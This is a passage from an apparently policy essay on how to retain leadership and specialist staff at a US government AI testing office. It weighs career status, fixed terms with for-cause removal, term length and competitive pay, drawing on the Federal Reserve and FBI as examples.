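Making the director a career official as well might have avoided some of the trouble in 2026. The White House could not easily have removed a career director for having worked at Anthropic, and a career deputy could have taken over openly when Elizabeth Kelly left. But career status does not protect people from pressure or stop them from resigning, and the export bureau lost many veterans despite their having it. Career status also gives new employees little protection in their first year.

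The main drawback is that elected leaders have less control. Spenkuch and colleagues found larger cost overruns on contracts whose managers belonged to the party opposed to the president. A testing office without powers also depends on the government listening to it, and a government that cannot choose the office's head may stop listening.

A fixed term is a compromise in which politicians choose an official but cannot replace them at will. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally count on filling only two of the seven seats. By law, the president can remove a governor only for cause, which is generally understood to mean misconduct or neglect rather than disagreement over policy.

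Without that protection, a fixed term is only a maximum. Congress gave directors of the FBI a single ten-year term in 1976 but did not limit the president's power to dismiss them. Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, served about seven and a half years and resigned in January 2025, after Trump had announced a replacement. Officials with full protection can still leave early, and most Federal Reserve governors leave well before their fourteen years are up.

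A five-year term for the head of the testing office, with removal only for cause, would have let Kelly stay after January 2025. It would not have kept Fall in the job if he left by choice. Such a law would probably also face a legal challenge, because presidents dispute Congress's power to limit whom they can dismiss.

Fourteen years would be far too long in AI. If 40% of technical knowledge goes out of date each year, as in the earlier illustration, only about 8% of a new director's technical knowledge will still be current after five years (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08). Directors keep learning, but one who stopped doing technical work on appointment could soon fall behind. A long-serving director also deals with the same few companies year after year, and may come to share their view of what is reasonable. An office that needs companies' permission to test their models is particularly exposed to this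 kind of regulatory capture.

### Competitive pay

Higher pay is the most direct way to keep people who would otherwise leave for money. British civil servants often change jobs to get a rise, so paying them more for staying in post should keep some of them. This is less likely to work for AI specialists, whose other offers can be worth many times a government salary.

Suppose the American testing office received the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill and employed 40 specialists. At a total cost of $250,000 each, they would take up half the budget. At $1 million each, they would cost twice the budget, before the office paid for any computing power. The office could afford exceptional pay for a handful of people, but colleagues doing similar work might resent it.

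Higher pay might have kept some experienced testers in government, particularly those who liked the work but had families to support. It would have prevented few of the best-known departures from OpenAI, where the people who left seldom complained about pay. High pay can also attract the wrong people, as Neumann saw in Kabul, and a government that competed mainly on money might get fewer recruits who care about the work.
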